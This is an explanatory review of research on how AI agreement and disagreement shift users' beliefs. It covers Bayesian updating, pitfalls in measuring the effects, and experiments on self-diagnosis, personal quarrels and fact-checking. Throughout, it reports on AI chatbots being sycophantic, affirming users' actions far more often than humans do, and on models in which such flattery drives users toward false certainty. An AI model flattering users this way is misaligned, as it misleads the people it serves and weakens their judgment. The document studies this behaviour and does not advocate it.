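# Why AI agreement strengthens beliefs and whether AI disagreement corrects them

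## How to tell whether agreement moves a belief more than disagreement

People often ask an AI assistant a question when they already have an answer in mind, such as a diagnosis for their symptoms, a side in a quarrel or a view on a policy. The reply supports or contradicts that answer, and the person comes away more sure, less sure or with a different answer. Researchers use the term "belief updating" for a change in how strongly someone believes something after receiving new information. Several have asked whether agreement from an AI strengthens a belief more than disagreement weakens it.

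*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on self-diagnosis in which participants' confidence rose by 0.96 points on a seven-point scale when a simulated AI symptom checker agreed with their choice, but fell by only 0.09 points when it disagreed. This is puzzling because someone who is already fairly confident, and who treats the assistant as a source of information, should lose more confidence from disagreement than they gain from agreement.

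The suspected fault is called asymmetric updating, which means shifting a belief more in response to information that supports it than to equally informative evidence against it. Asymmetric updating is difficult to show mainly because the supporting and opposing evidence must be equally informative.

Much of the worry about AI agreement concerns sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or side with users more than the facts warrant. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has signalled a belief or preference, the reply shifts toward it, and the shift reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Warmth toward a user who is right therefore does not qualify. Validation is broader and covers any response that endorses the user's view, choice or reasoning, whether or not the endorsement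 is warranted. Experimenters who script an AI to endorse whatever a participant chose are studying validation, which does not by itself establish whether the participant was wrong to be reassured.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayes' rule gives the change in belief that probability theory prescribes for a given prior belief and a source of given reliability. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a belief of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. The other ingredient is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Then:

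new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

For example, a user might be 80% sure of an answer to a two-option question and ask an assistant that is right 70% of the time whichever option is correct. The assistant will agree with probability 0.7 if the user is right and 0.3 if the user is wrong. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 7/3 and raises the odds that the user is right from 4 to about 9.3, which is a belief of about 90%. Disagreement has a likelihood ratio of 3/7 and lowers the odds from 4 to about 1.7, a belief of about 63%.

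Agreement and disagreement shift the user's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) by the same amount, 0.85 up or down, but agreement raises their confidence by 10 percentage points while disagreement lowers it by 17. The loss is larger because a confident user expects agreement. By their own estimate, the chance of agreement is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, so the likely small gain exactly balances the less likely large loss. If agreement raised their confidence and disagreement didn't lower it, they could expect to grow more certain just by asking, whatever the truth, which would be inconsistent with any coherent set of probabilities.

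The difference depends on the user's initial confidence. At 50%, agreement raises confidence by 20 points and disagreement lowers it by the same amount. At 95%, agreement raises it by about 3 points and disagreement lowers it by about 6. If the user's confidence is lower than the assistant's reliability, disagreement should make the user switch answers. For example, it lowers confidence in the original answer from 60% to 39%.

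The example assumes an adviser that errs equally often in both directions, and real ones may not. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 US residents judged from photographs whether people were over 21 and then saw an AI recommendation. The AI recommended "over 21" for 82.5% of the people who were over 21 and for 30% of those who were not, so this recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 2.75 for the person being over 21. Its "under 21" recommendation had a ratio of 4 for the person not being over 21. For a participant who thought someone was over 21, disagreement was therefore stronger evidence than agreement.

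The example also assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the user's. In the photograph task, the participant and the AI judged the same image, and a face that looks old for its age may mislead both. Kovach and colleagues note that the simple formula holds only if, for a given true age, the AI's recommendation does not depend on what the participant saw. When their errors overlap, agreement is weaker evidence than the AI's accuracy alone would suggest.

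A sycophantic assistant's answers are not independent of the user's. Suppose the assistant in the worked example repeats the user's answer half the time regardless of the facts, and otherwise judges as before. It now agrees with probability 0.85 if the user is right and 0.65 if the user is wrong, so agreement should raise an 80% belief only to about 84%. Disagreement should still lower the belief to 63%, because the assistant never disagrees out of flattery. If the assistant always agrees, its agreement carries no information and the belief should stay at 80%. A user who knows about the sycophancy should therefore react much more to disagreement than to agreement, the reverse of the pattern in the self-diagnosis experiment.

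Users are worse off if they don't know that a chatbot is sycophantic. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. This user can still become nearly certain of something false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) derives the same kind of error in a related model, where the chatbot selects evidence to fit the user's hypothesis. The user becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth.

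How far an answer should move users depends on how reliable they think the assistant is. Someone who believes it guesses at random should not change their belief at all. General distrust can't explain why disagreement has less effect than agreement, because it also brings the likelihood ratio of agreement closer to 1. For distrust to produce the asymmetry, it has to arise when the assistant disagrees, whether rationally or not.

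In the photograph experiment, AI disagreement lowered participants' beliefs more than the benchmark formula predicts when they were confident, and less when they were unsure. When participants were at least 90% sure that a person was over 21 and the AI disagreed, their average belief fell from 97.6% to 77.6%, whereas the formula, using the AI's true error rates, gives a fall to roughly 91%. When they were only 50% to 60% sure, disagreement lowered their belief by about 8 points, whereas the formula gives about 30. These are averages, and in 78.6% of all cases participants did not change their estimate. Kovach and colleagues told half the participants how accurate the AI was, and those participants updated much as the others did.

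### Three outcomes that can disagree

Studies of belief updating use three outcomes. Confidence is how sure a person says they are of their current answer. A switch is a change from the initial answer to another. Signed belief change is how much belief in the initial answer rises or falls, even after a switch, which counts as movement past the neutral point. The table shows all three for a user who starts 80% sure of answer A when the only other option is B.

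| Final belief | Change in confidence | Switch | Signed belief change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure of A | +10 | no | +10 |
| 63% sure of A | −17 | no | −17 |
| 80% sure of B | 0 | yes | −60 |
| 90% sure of B | +10 | yes | −70 |

A user's confidence rating can stay the same or rise even when they have completely reversed their opinion. This is a serious problem for any claim of asymmetry based on confidence ratings, because even a perfect Bayesian can produce the asymmetry. In the earlier example, the user is 60% sure and the assistant is right 70% of the time. Agreement raises the user's confidence from 60% to 78%. Disagreement makes them switch answers and leaves them 61% sure of the new one. The confidence measure therefore shows an 18-point gain from agreement and no loss from disagreement, even though the user weighed both messages correctly.

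The average change in confidence in the self-diagnosis data also combines people who switched answers with people who kept them. Participants switched in 45.7% of the cases where the AI disagreed. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues report that those who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, while those who kept their diagnosis became 0.36 points less confident. The overall fall of 0.09 points is the average across both groups. Analyzing only the people who kept their diagnosis makes clear which diagnosis each rating refers to, but it leaves out the people whom the disagreement moved most.

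Switch rates have the opposite weakness. People have little reason to switch after an adviser agrees with them, so the switch rate after agreement will be close to zero however strongly agreement affects them. A high switch rate after disagreement is good evidence that disagreement has an effect, but it cannot show whether that effect is larger or smaller than the effect of agreement.

Signed belief change is the outcome that best fits the question. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) recorded it in an experiment with 304 people, who marked each belief on a slider from 0 to 100 that could not be left at 50. Subtracting 50 gives a number whose sign is the person's stance and whose size is their conviction. Let x be this number before the AI's message, y the number after it, and a either +1 or −1 according to the AI's stance. The person has switched sides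 if x × y is negative, and the shift toward the AI is a × (y − x).

With this measure, the apparent asymmetry reversed. Beliefs moved about 25 points further toward the AI's position when participants thought it disagreed with them than when they thought it agreed, after adjusting for initial belief strength and task features. Wu and colleagues sorted the responses by type. In 28.7% of cases participants grew surer of a view the AI shared, in 21.0% they switched to the AI's side, and in 9.0% they kept an opposing view but held it less strongly. Beliefs did not move in another 22.1% of cases, and moved away from the AI's position in 19.3%. Recording only final answers would not capture the strengthening or the weakening.

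Signed change has its own bias, though, because a person at 80 on a 0–100 slider can move up only 20 points but down 80. Converting to log-odds evens out the scale, but reports of exactly 0% or 100% become infinite, so Kovach and colleagues had to treat them as 0.5% and 99.5% to fit their Bayesian model. Responses on a seven-point agreement scale can't be converted this way, because nobody knows what probability a "5" stands for.

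### Compared with what?

The simplest design is to ask the same people for a rating before and after they hear from the AI. This shows whether their ratings changed, but the AI may not be the only cause. People also think a little longer or get used to the scale, and those whose first rating was unusually high tend to give a more ordinary second one. Such drift can make equal effects look unequal. Suppose agreement adds 0.4 points, disagreement removes 0.4, and answering a second time adds 0.3 by itself. The study would then show a gain of 0.7 and a loss of 0.1. The self-diagnosis figures would fit an equal effect of about half a point in each direction if answering again had by itself raised ratings by about 0.44 points. Nothing in that experiment suggests that it did, but no group answered twice without advice, so the possibility can't be ruled out.

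Another design randomly assigns people to a validating or a challenging AI and compares the two groups afterwards. Randomization removes the drift, which is the same in both groups, but the difference between them doesn't show which group moved. In one experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who used a non-sycophantic one. That difference could come entirely from the first chatbot reassuring people or entirely from the second correcting them. The result is useful for choosing between the two chatbots, but it doesn't show whether agreement moves beliefs more than disagreement does.

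To separate the effect of agreement from the effect of disagreement, a study needs a control group that answers the same questions without talking to an AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, criticize the quarrel experiments for lacking one, and their own results show how much it can change the interpretation. They asked people which way they were leaning on a decision, then assigned them to an ordinary chatbot, a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, or no chat. They then measured the gap between the final decisions of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Compared with no chat, neither chatbot drove people apart. The ordinary one narrowed the gap by 0.22 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one narrowed it by 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero. Without the control group, the study would have shown only that the gap was 0.18 standard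 deviations wider with the more sycophantic chatbot than with the ordinary one, which could be mistaken for sycophancy driving people apart.

With a control group, researchers can tell which group's beliefs changed, but the agreeing and disagreeing messages may still not be equally informative. In a free conversation, a chatbot that challenges the user may offer better or worse arguments than one that validates them, and no one can calculate the likelihood ratio of either set of arguments. The cleanest tests of asymmetry therefore use short messages from a source of known accuracy. The studies closest to everyday use can usually establish only that one kind of conversation had a larger effect than another.

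### Ceilings, and falls that miss significance

A ceiling effect occurs when people start so near the top of a scale that they cannot rise much further. In the photograph experiment, participants who were at least 90% sure that a person was over 21 moved by an average of 0.8 points when the AI agreed. They had little room to rise, so this small change does not show that agreement has no effect on confident people. A ceiling hides the effect of agreement, which makes asymmetric updating look smaller than it is, or reversed. The problem is worse for yes-or-no decisions, since a person who was already going to cooperate cannot cooperate more. For the tasks of this kind in their study, Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also analysed participants' certainty about the choice.

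Confidence ratings also have a floor. On a two-option question, a person's confidence in their current answer cannot sensibly fall below 50%, because below that they would consider the other answer more likely. This limits how large a loss a study can record after disagreement, which exaggerates the gap between the effects of agreement and disagreement. A ceiling limits gains, so it cannot by itself explain a large gain paired with a small loss.

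A small fall in confidence after disagreement can be real even if it is not statistically significant. Suppose confidence rises by 0.40 points after agreement and falls by 0.15 after disagreement, each with a standard error of 0.10. Only the rise is statistically significant, but it would be a mistake to report that disagreement had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the change after disagreement runs from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.05, so the data are compatible with a fall nearly as large as the rise. The data also don't establish that the two effects differ in size, because the difference of 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.14 (if the two estimates are independent) and is not significant either.

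Evidence that there is no meaningful effect requires a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any effect large enough to matter. The estimate for the more sycophantic chatbot comes closer to meeting this standard. Its effect on the gap was −0.033 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.036, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to +0.04. The effect may not be exactly zero, but the chatbot is very unlikely to have widened the gap by much in those tasks.

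A test for asymmetry should compare how much confidence rises after agreement with how much it falls after disagreement. Where beliefs are probabilities, it should also compare both changes with the Bayesian benchmark. An easy mistake is to show only that confidence changed more favourably after agreement than after disagreement. If a person's confidence rose by half a point after agreement and fell by half a point after disagreement, that difference would be a full point, even though both moved the belief equally.

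### Weaker, null and reversed effects

People discussing this research often confuse three claims: that AI disagreement moves beliefs less than agreement does, that it has no effect, and that it backfires, making people more convinced of what the AI disputed.

The most modest claim is that disagreement has a weaker effect than agreement. An assistant whose disagreement counts for half as much as it should can still correct a false belief, given stronger evidence or more of it. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a similar pattern for panels of several AI advisers. Across three prediction tasks, confidence rose by 0.40 to 0.51 points when the panel was unanimous and fell by 0.21 to 0.23 when it was divided. The falls were all statistically significant and about half the size of the rises. But the advisers were disagreeing with each other, so even a divided panel may have given a participant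 some support. The comparison is therefore only a rough guide to what happens when a single assistant disagrees with someone.

If disagreement had no effect, an assistant's correct objection would not help the people who most needed it. An average change near zero is not enough to show that disagreement has no effect, because people may have moved in opposite directions. This happened in the self-diagnosis experiment, where nearly half the participants' answers changed while mean confidence hardly did.

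To show that disagreement backfires, researchers need evidence that belief in the disputed answer ends up higher than it would have been without the AI. Individual cases of belief rising after disagreement are weak evidence, because some second ratings will be higher by chance and some people misread what the AI told them. Wu and colleagues found that participants mistook the AI's stance in about 10% of cases. When they classified responses by the stance participants thought the AI had taken, the share moving away from the AI's stance fell from 19.3% to 12.2%.

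## Advice on personal dilemmas that takes or opposes the user's side

People often ask AI assistants about choices that have no correct answer to look up, such as whether to apologize after a quarrel. Experiments on such advice have found that people are more convinced they were right after an AI approves of what they did than after an AI condemns it. They also think better of the approving AI.

People may accept an AI's support and protect themselves from its criticism by thinking less of the AI. Showing this requires evidence that disagreement has little effect on their beliefs, and that their lower opinion of the AI is the reason.

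### Advice on choices without a right answer

Personal dilemmas have no standard for how far advice should move a belief, because a likelihood ratio requires a fact that the adviser can be right or wrong about. Someone who sees the choice as a matter of personal values could reasonably ignore an AI that disagrees, but should then also ignore one that agrees. So if agreement raises their confidence and disagreement doesn't lower it, the lack of a right answer doesn't justify the increase.

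Such a rise may occur because confidence ratings partly measure comfort. Hearing that somebody else finds a choice defensible can reassure a person without telling them anything about how the choice will turn out. Alternatively, agreeing responses may add more than opposing ones. A person who has just chosen between two courses has probably already thought of the main objection, so a response that repeats it adds nothing new, while an agreeing response may supply a reason they hadn't considered. A study could separate these explanations by varying whether the AI's arguments were new to the participant.

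Such a study would need many participants to show that disagreement has no effect. The researchers could use an equivalence test, which checks whether the data exclude changes as large as a limit set in advance. Suppose that limit is an average change of 0.2 standard deviations (of the individual changes). If a disagreeing reply truly has no effect, the test would succeed about 85% of the time with 240 people reading that reply, but only about 11% of the time with 80.

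The effect of advice may also depend on whether the user can respond to it. Some experiments show participants a single reply, whereas in ordinary use a person can object, ask why, or add a detail they left out. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change participants' minds while presenting itself as either an AI or a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and the AI persuaded them more. Tomaino's explanation is that arguing makes people come up with reasons for the view they already hold, and that they see little point in arguing with an AI because they assume it won't change its position. When participants instead received a message they could not answer, the AI was no more persuasive than the supposed human.

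The AI's advantage over a human persuader can vanish in a single reply because the human does better when nobody can argue back, so losing that advantage doesn't show that AI disagreement is weakest in this format. If anything, Tomaino's account gives a reason to expect less resistance to a single message that the participant can't answer than to a conversation. But a single message contains only the arguments its author thought to include, and it can't respond to the participant's actual reasons.

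### Quarrels in which the AI approves or condemns

Other people's verdict on a quarrel can serve as a rough substitute for a right answer. In the version of their study published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided against the writer in every post. When Cheng and colleagues had each model give only a verdict, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

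The measure for open-ended advice counts only replies that explicitly endorse or reject what the user did. The median model gave such a reply to 885 of 3,027 general advice questions. The other replies were neutral or endorsed the user only by implication, though the models still endorsed users much more often than humans did when the researchers counted those replies in other ways. The tests ran between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those tested.

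The *Science* version reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 804 people each read about one of four quarrels posted on Reddit and imagined being the poster. They then saw either a reply from OpenAI's GPT-4o that sided with the poster or a rewritten reply that followed the human verdict that the poster was wrong. In another, 800 people recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. Both groups then rated how right they (or the poster) had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship. The repair score averaged three items, on apologizing, trying to improve the situation, and changing something about oneself.

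The table gives the estimated difference between the sycophantic and the non-sycophantic AI, with 95% confidence intervals. The trust scale ran from 0 to 7, and all other scales ran from 1 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
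| Quality of the response | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | +0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | +0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) |
| Wish to use it again | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

These are large effects on judgment for one short exchange. The effect on participants' sense of being in the right was twice as large for the imagined quarrel, even though those participants read a single reply and the others talked for eight rounds. People may hold more firmly to their view of their own conduct than of a stranger's. The experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure, but the comparison suggests that a single reply can change people's judgments.

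The name "non-sycophantic" is misleading for the comparison chatbot in the experiment on people's own quarrels, because it was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The sycophantic version was instructed to treat them as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. Neither set of instructions depended on what the person had done. Cheng and colleagues had deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes quarrels, and no outside judge had ruled on them, so we can't tell which chatbot was closer to the truth in a given case. The experiment therefore compares automatic approval with automatic condemnation, whereas in the imagined quarrels the opposing reply at least followed a human verdict.

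Without a control group, the one-point gap doesn't show which chatbot changed people's ratings. The reported differences and percentages imply that people ended up at about 5.2 on the seven-point scale after the approving chatbot and about 4.2 after the condemning one. Approval caused the whole gap if people would have rated themselves 4.2 without any chat, whereas condemnation caused it if they would have rated themselves 5.2. The second case would be a striking example of AI disagreement changing minds. Most people who recall a quarrel probably think they were more right than wrong, which would mean the condemning chatbot caused some of the gap, but the experiment can't confirm this because participants gave their rating only after the conversation.

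People in the live experiment were more convinced they were right after the approving chatbot than after the condemning one. The experiment did not record how convinced they were beforehand, so it cannot show whether either chatbot made them more convinced. Summaries of the result tend to omit this, as when Stanford University (2026) announced that users "became more convinced they were right".

In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or consider that person's point of view. Apart from the verdicts themselves, this could explain some of the difference in users' willingness to apologize. A chatbot that took the user's side but also described the other person's point of view might do less damage, and one that condemned the user without mentioning the other person might do less good. The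 experiment didn't include either kind of chatbot.

### How disagreement changes the way people see the AI

In both of these experiments, people trusted the approving AI more and were more eager to use it again. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* that participants in other experiments viewed disagreeable chatbots as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. Disagreeing with users therefore seems to damage an AI's reputation fairly reliably, but it is much less clear whether that damage also weakens the AI's effect on belief.

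A low rating after disagreement has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have decided that the AI was biased or didn't understand people, and discounted its advice for that reason, which might even be sensible. Or they may have been unpersuaded or annoyed, and rated the AI lower as a result. Researchers can't tell which happened from ratings collected after the disagreement. To find out, they have to vary how the AI comes across while keeping its verdict the same.

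Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply to the imagined quarrels in two styles, one machine-like and one casual and warm, like a close friend. The style made no difference to how right participants thought they were, but it did affect what they thought of the AI. If the machine-like style is the baseline in their regressions, the coefficients imply that approval raised moral trust by 0.61 points in that style and by practically nothing in the friendly one. The effect of approval on how much people wanted to use the AI again shrank from 0.83 to 0.26, although that difference between the styles was only just significant. When the reply was friendly, people seem to have trusted the AI almost as much if it told them they were wrong as if it approved.

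Warmth improved the AI's standing but did not change its influence on the verdict, which counts against the idea that an AI's disagreement would carry more weight if the AI seemed warmer. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* describes a result that goes further. Sidney Scott-Sharoni had participants answer trivia questions, see an AI's response and decide whether to change their answers. The more humanlike they rated the AI, the less they changed their answers.

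Trivia is a poor match for personal dilemmas. A machine-like manner may suggest reliability about facts but incompetence about feelings, and Scott-Sharoni's result is a correlation with participants' own ratings. The imagined quarrels are a closer match, but participants were judging other people's conduct. People defending their own decisions might be more eager for a reason to dismiss the AI. So far, there is better evidence that people think less of an AI that disagrees with them than for any claim about how that opinion affects their beliefs.

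If people avoid an assistant that has contradicted them, they will hear fewer corrections, which could make their beliefs less accurate in the long run, however well each correction works. The evidence that people avoid such assistants comes from stated intentions, and people who say they would rather not return to a chatbot may well return when they next need it.

### Enjoyment, effort and the default chatbot

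Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, asked 438 participants to each pick a romantic or relationship problem that they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated their thinking, one challenged it, and one was a popular model without special instructions, a comparison that the quarrel experiments lacked. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, people who talked with the validating chatbot were more drawn to it, enjoyed the conversation more and were more inclined to use it again. People who talked with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as greater cognitive engagement, or effort spent reasoning about the problem.

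So a chatbot can be less pleasant and still get something useful out of people. But people can feel they have learned something when they haven't, and with a relationship problem there is no test to check. The longer replies are also ambiguous, because a person who writes more after a challenge may be reconsidering or may be building a better defence of their original view. If Tomaino is right that arguing strengthens the original view, building that defence would leave people more entrenched. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to read the replies for concessions and new considerations, and measure belief before and after.

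Average confidence could stay the same after a challenge because some people might become less sure of their position while others convince themselves further. An experiment could check for this by comparing how much the changes in confidence vary after disagreement and after a neutral reply. More variation after disagreement would mean that it had affected people in different directions.

Lee reports that the default and validating chatbots had much the same effects on attraction, enjoyment and engagement. This is a null result, so the two may still have differed somewhat. If the three groups were equal in size, the 95% interval for a comparison between two of them would extend about 0.23 standard deviations either side of the estimate. However, Cheng and colleagues offer some independent support for the similarity. They found that their sycophantic chatbot endorsed users' actions about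 as often as commercial models did.

If ordinary chatbots do behave much like the validating ones, the difference in effect between validating and challenging chatbots roughly estimates what would change if people who now get validation got opposition instead. Without a no-chat control, it can't show whether today's chatbots leave people more convinced than if they had asked nobody. A default model also may not validate to the same degree on every subject. In Conlon and Schwardmann's decision tasks, the ordinary chatbot brought people with opposite leanings closer together, which is hard to explain if it mostly endorsed whatever each of them already thought.

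Hall and Hart also ask whether AI makes people's thinking lax or people's wish for validation makes AI agreeable, and according to Lee, they lean toward the second explanation. Their experiment supports this only in part, by showing that people like a validating chatbot when they are given one. Each participant talked with a single chatbot, so nobody chose between being validated and being challenged, or knew what the alternative was like. People who had tried both, and knew that one would approve of almost anything, might not choose the validating one.

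## Self-diagnosis, fact-checking and betting experiments

An adviser can be right or wrong about a diagnosis, a fact or a price, so it is reasonable to give some weight to its disagreement on these subjects. The self-diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues most directly supports the claim that people are swayed by an AI's agreement but disregard its disagreement. But participants gave up nearly half of the diagnoses that the AI contradicted, so whether the claim holds depends on what counts as changing one's mind.

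### The self-diagnosis experiment

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 people each read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each one, participants picked the most likely of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, listened to a spoken AI recommendation, and then picked and rated again. The recommendation named a diagnosis and gave a reason in two or three sentences, for example that the symptoms had begun right after a large meal. The researchers had scripted the recommendations so that, whatever the participant chose, the AI backed the participant's own diagnosis in four cases and a different one in the other four.

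The AI confirmed the participant's diagnosis in 324 trials and contradicted it in another 324. Average confidence went from 4.46 to 5.42 after a confirmation, and from 4.42 to 4.34 after a contradiction. Participants changed their diagnosis in 148 of the contradicted trials (45.7%) and in only 4 of the confirmed ones (1.2%). Most participants (79%) changed at least one diagnosis after a contradiction, so the changes didn't come from just a few impressionable people.

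The researchers aren't medical professionals. They wrote the cases from an artificially generated dataset of diseases and symptoms and didn't score any diagnosis as correct. The experiment therefore shows how far people followed the AI, but not whether they were right to. Despite the "self-diagnosis" in the title, participants diagnosed a stranger, so they had little reason to hope for one answer over another. A person worried about their own symptoms might react differently.

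The study was designed mainly to compare a warm, human-sounding voice with a flat, machine-like one. Participants clearly heard the difference, but it had no detectable effect on their diagnoses, confidence or response times. Similarly, a friendlier style didn't change people's verdicts in the imagined quarrels described earlier.

### Counting a switch as lost belief

The average fall of 0.09 points mixes ratings of old and new diagnoses, so it doesn't measure how much belief people lost in their original answer. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues don't report signed belief change, which would measure this, so the rough estimate below is this report's own calculation from their averages.

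As reported earlier, confidence fell by 0.36 points when participants kept their diagnosis after a contradiction (176 trials) and rose by 0.24 when they switched (148 trials). If those who switched started at the overall average of 4.42, they ended at 4.66. Treating confidence in a rival diagnosis as negative belief in the original one, their belief went from +4.42 to −4.66, a fall of 9.08 points. The average fall over all the contradicted trials is then:

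(148 × 9.08 + 176 × 0.36) / 324 ≈ 4.3 points

That is about four and a half times the 0.96-point gain after confirmation. On this measure the AI's disagreement had much the larger effect.

The estimate is crude, partly because it assumes that the people who switched started out as confident as everyone else, when they were probably less sure. If they had started at 3.5, the average fall would be about 3.5 points, still more than three times the gain. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues have published their trial-level data, so other researchers could replace this assumption with the real starting values.

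The confidence scale is a harder problem because it has no negative half. A rating of 1 means very low confidence, not neutrality, so the calculation would count even a switch between two answers both rated 1 as a fall of two points.

This problem is worse with three options. Suppose someone gives the three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the AI's advice changes these to 35%, 50% and 15%. They switch to the second diagnosis and are as confident in it as they were in the first, but their belief in the first has fallen by only 15 percentage points. Treating the switch as a complete reversal greatly exaggerates the change.

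A more cautious rule would set belief in the original diagnosis to the lowest point on the scale after a switch. The table compares the rules, again assuming that people who switched started at 4.42.

| How a switch counts | Change for a person who switches | Average change after contradiction | Size relative to the gain after confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a change in confidence, whichever diagnosis it refers to | +0.24 | −0.09 | 0.1 times |
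| As a fall to the bottom of the scale | −3.42 | −1.8 | 1.8 times |
| As a move past zero | −9.08 | −4.3 | 4.5 times |

The result depends almost entirely on how far people's belief in a diagnosis fell when they abandoned it. If it fell by about 1.7 points on average, contradiction and confirmation had equal effects. For many people it probably fell further, since they now preferred another diagnosis and were fairly confident in it, but the experiment didn't measure this. It could have done so by asking participants to divide 100 points among the three diagnoses before and after the advice.

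### The case for confirmation bias

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret their results as confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, trust or weigh evidence more when it fits what one already believes. They accept that deference could explain the switching, since someone who simply follows the AI will switch often after a contradiction and never after a confirmation. But they argue that pure deference would change confidence by similar amounts in both directions, and confidence rose a lot after confirmation while barely falling after contradiction.

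The main statistical model, which gives less weight to outlying trials, estimates a rise of 0.82 points in the ratings and a fall of 0.19. The difference of 0.63 points (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.84) is not due to chance, but some of it could still be the general drift in second ratings discussed earlier.

The argument about deference is weaker. As the earlier two-option example showed, an unbiased person need not lose confidence after switching, and with three options they can gain some. For example, suppose someone gives their preferred diagnosis a probability of 50% and the two others 25% each. They consult an AI that is right 70% of the time and divides its errors evenly between the wrong options. If the AI agrees, Bayes' rule raises their belief from 50% to 82%. If it recommends one of the other diagnoses, their belief in the original falls to 26% and their belief in the AI's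 choice rises to 61%, so they should switch and report more confidence than before. The small rise in confidence among participants who switched is about what one would expect if they took the contradiction seriously.

This explanation fits participants who kept their diagnosis less well. People who are already confident should lose more from disagreement than they gain from agreement, yet these participants lost only 0.36 points.

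Röthlingshöfer and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the 76.5% of trials in which people kept their first answer, so that both ratings referred to the same diagnosis. The change in confidence was still 1.08 points higher after confirmation than after contradiction. This figure is the rise after confirmation plus the fall after contradiction, so it isn't a test of which was larger, though the rise clearly was.

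Because the analysis includes only people who kept their diagnosis, it leaves out those whom disagreement moved most. Almost everyone kept their diagnosis after a confirmation, so the analysis compares how nearly everyone reacted to agreement with how the less persuadable half reacted to disagreement.

This selection could produce the whole imbalance by itself. Suppose the AI's advice changes confidence in the original diagnosis by 0.36 points in 54.3% of trials and by 1.67 points in the other 45.7%, whether the AI agrees or disagrees. Suppose also that the larger change is enough to make people switch when the AI disagrees. Confidence then rises by 0.96 points on average when the AI agrees, and falls by 0.36 points among people who keep their diagnosis when it disagrees. These figures match the observed ones, even though the hypothetical participants have no bias toward agreement. There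 is no evidence that the real participants behaved like this, but the analysis of kept answers can't rule it out.

The researchers also point out that every participant received both kinds of advice, so differences between stubborn and suggestible people can't explain the results. That holds for the full set of trials, but it doesn't remove the selection problem, because the same person may be sure of one case and open to persuasion on the next.

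Their remaining evidence is that participants took an average of 6.0 seconds to make a final choice after a contradiction and 2.7 seconds after a confirmation. This difference could well come from confirmation bias, but an unbiased person would also take longer after a contradiction, because they have two diagnoses to weigh when the AI disagrees and nothing left to decide when it agrees. If anything, the extra time suggests that participants didn't simply dismiss the contradiction.

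The experiment is good evidence that agreement makes people more confident and that contradiction often changes their answer. It doesn't show that agreement changed belief in the original diagnosis more than disagreement did. The experiment was fairly small and not preregistered. Most participants came from the researchers' extended personal networks, and 85% were under 35.

### Fact-checking and opinions

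Wu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by using the slider described earlier, which ran from one side of a question to the other. Their 304 participants judged 12 factual claims as true or false and rated their agreement with 12 controversial opinions, then answered again after reading an AI's message. The AI supported the participant's view on half of the opinions and opposed it on the other half. It always gave the right answer on the factual claims, but participants didn't know that.

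Participants' accuracy on factual judgments rose from 63.3% to 80.0%, and this improvement came from people whom the AI had contradicted. On opinions, which had no right answer, agreement with the AI rose almost as much, from 50.0% to 65.2%.

Wu and colleagues measured switching separately from the shift toward the AI's position. The shift averaged 15.4 points on factual claims and 10.9 on opinions. As reported earlier, it was about 25 points larger for messages that participants took as disagreement, but these averages don't show that difference because they combine agreeing and disagreeing messages.

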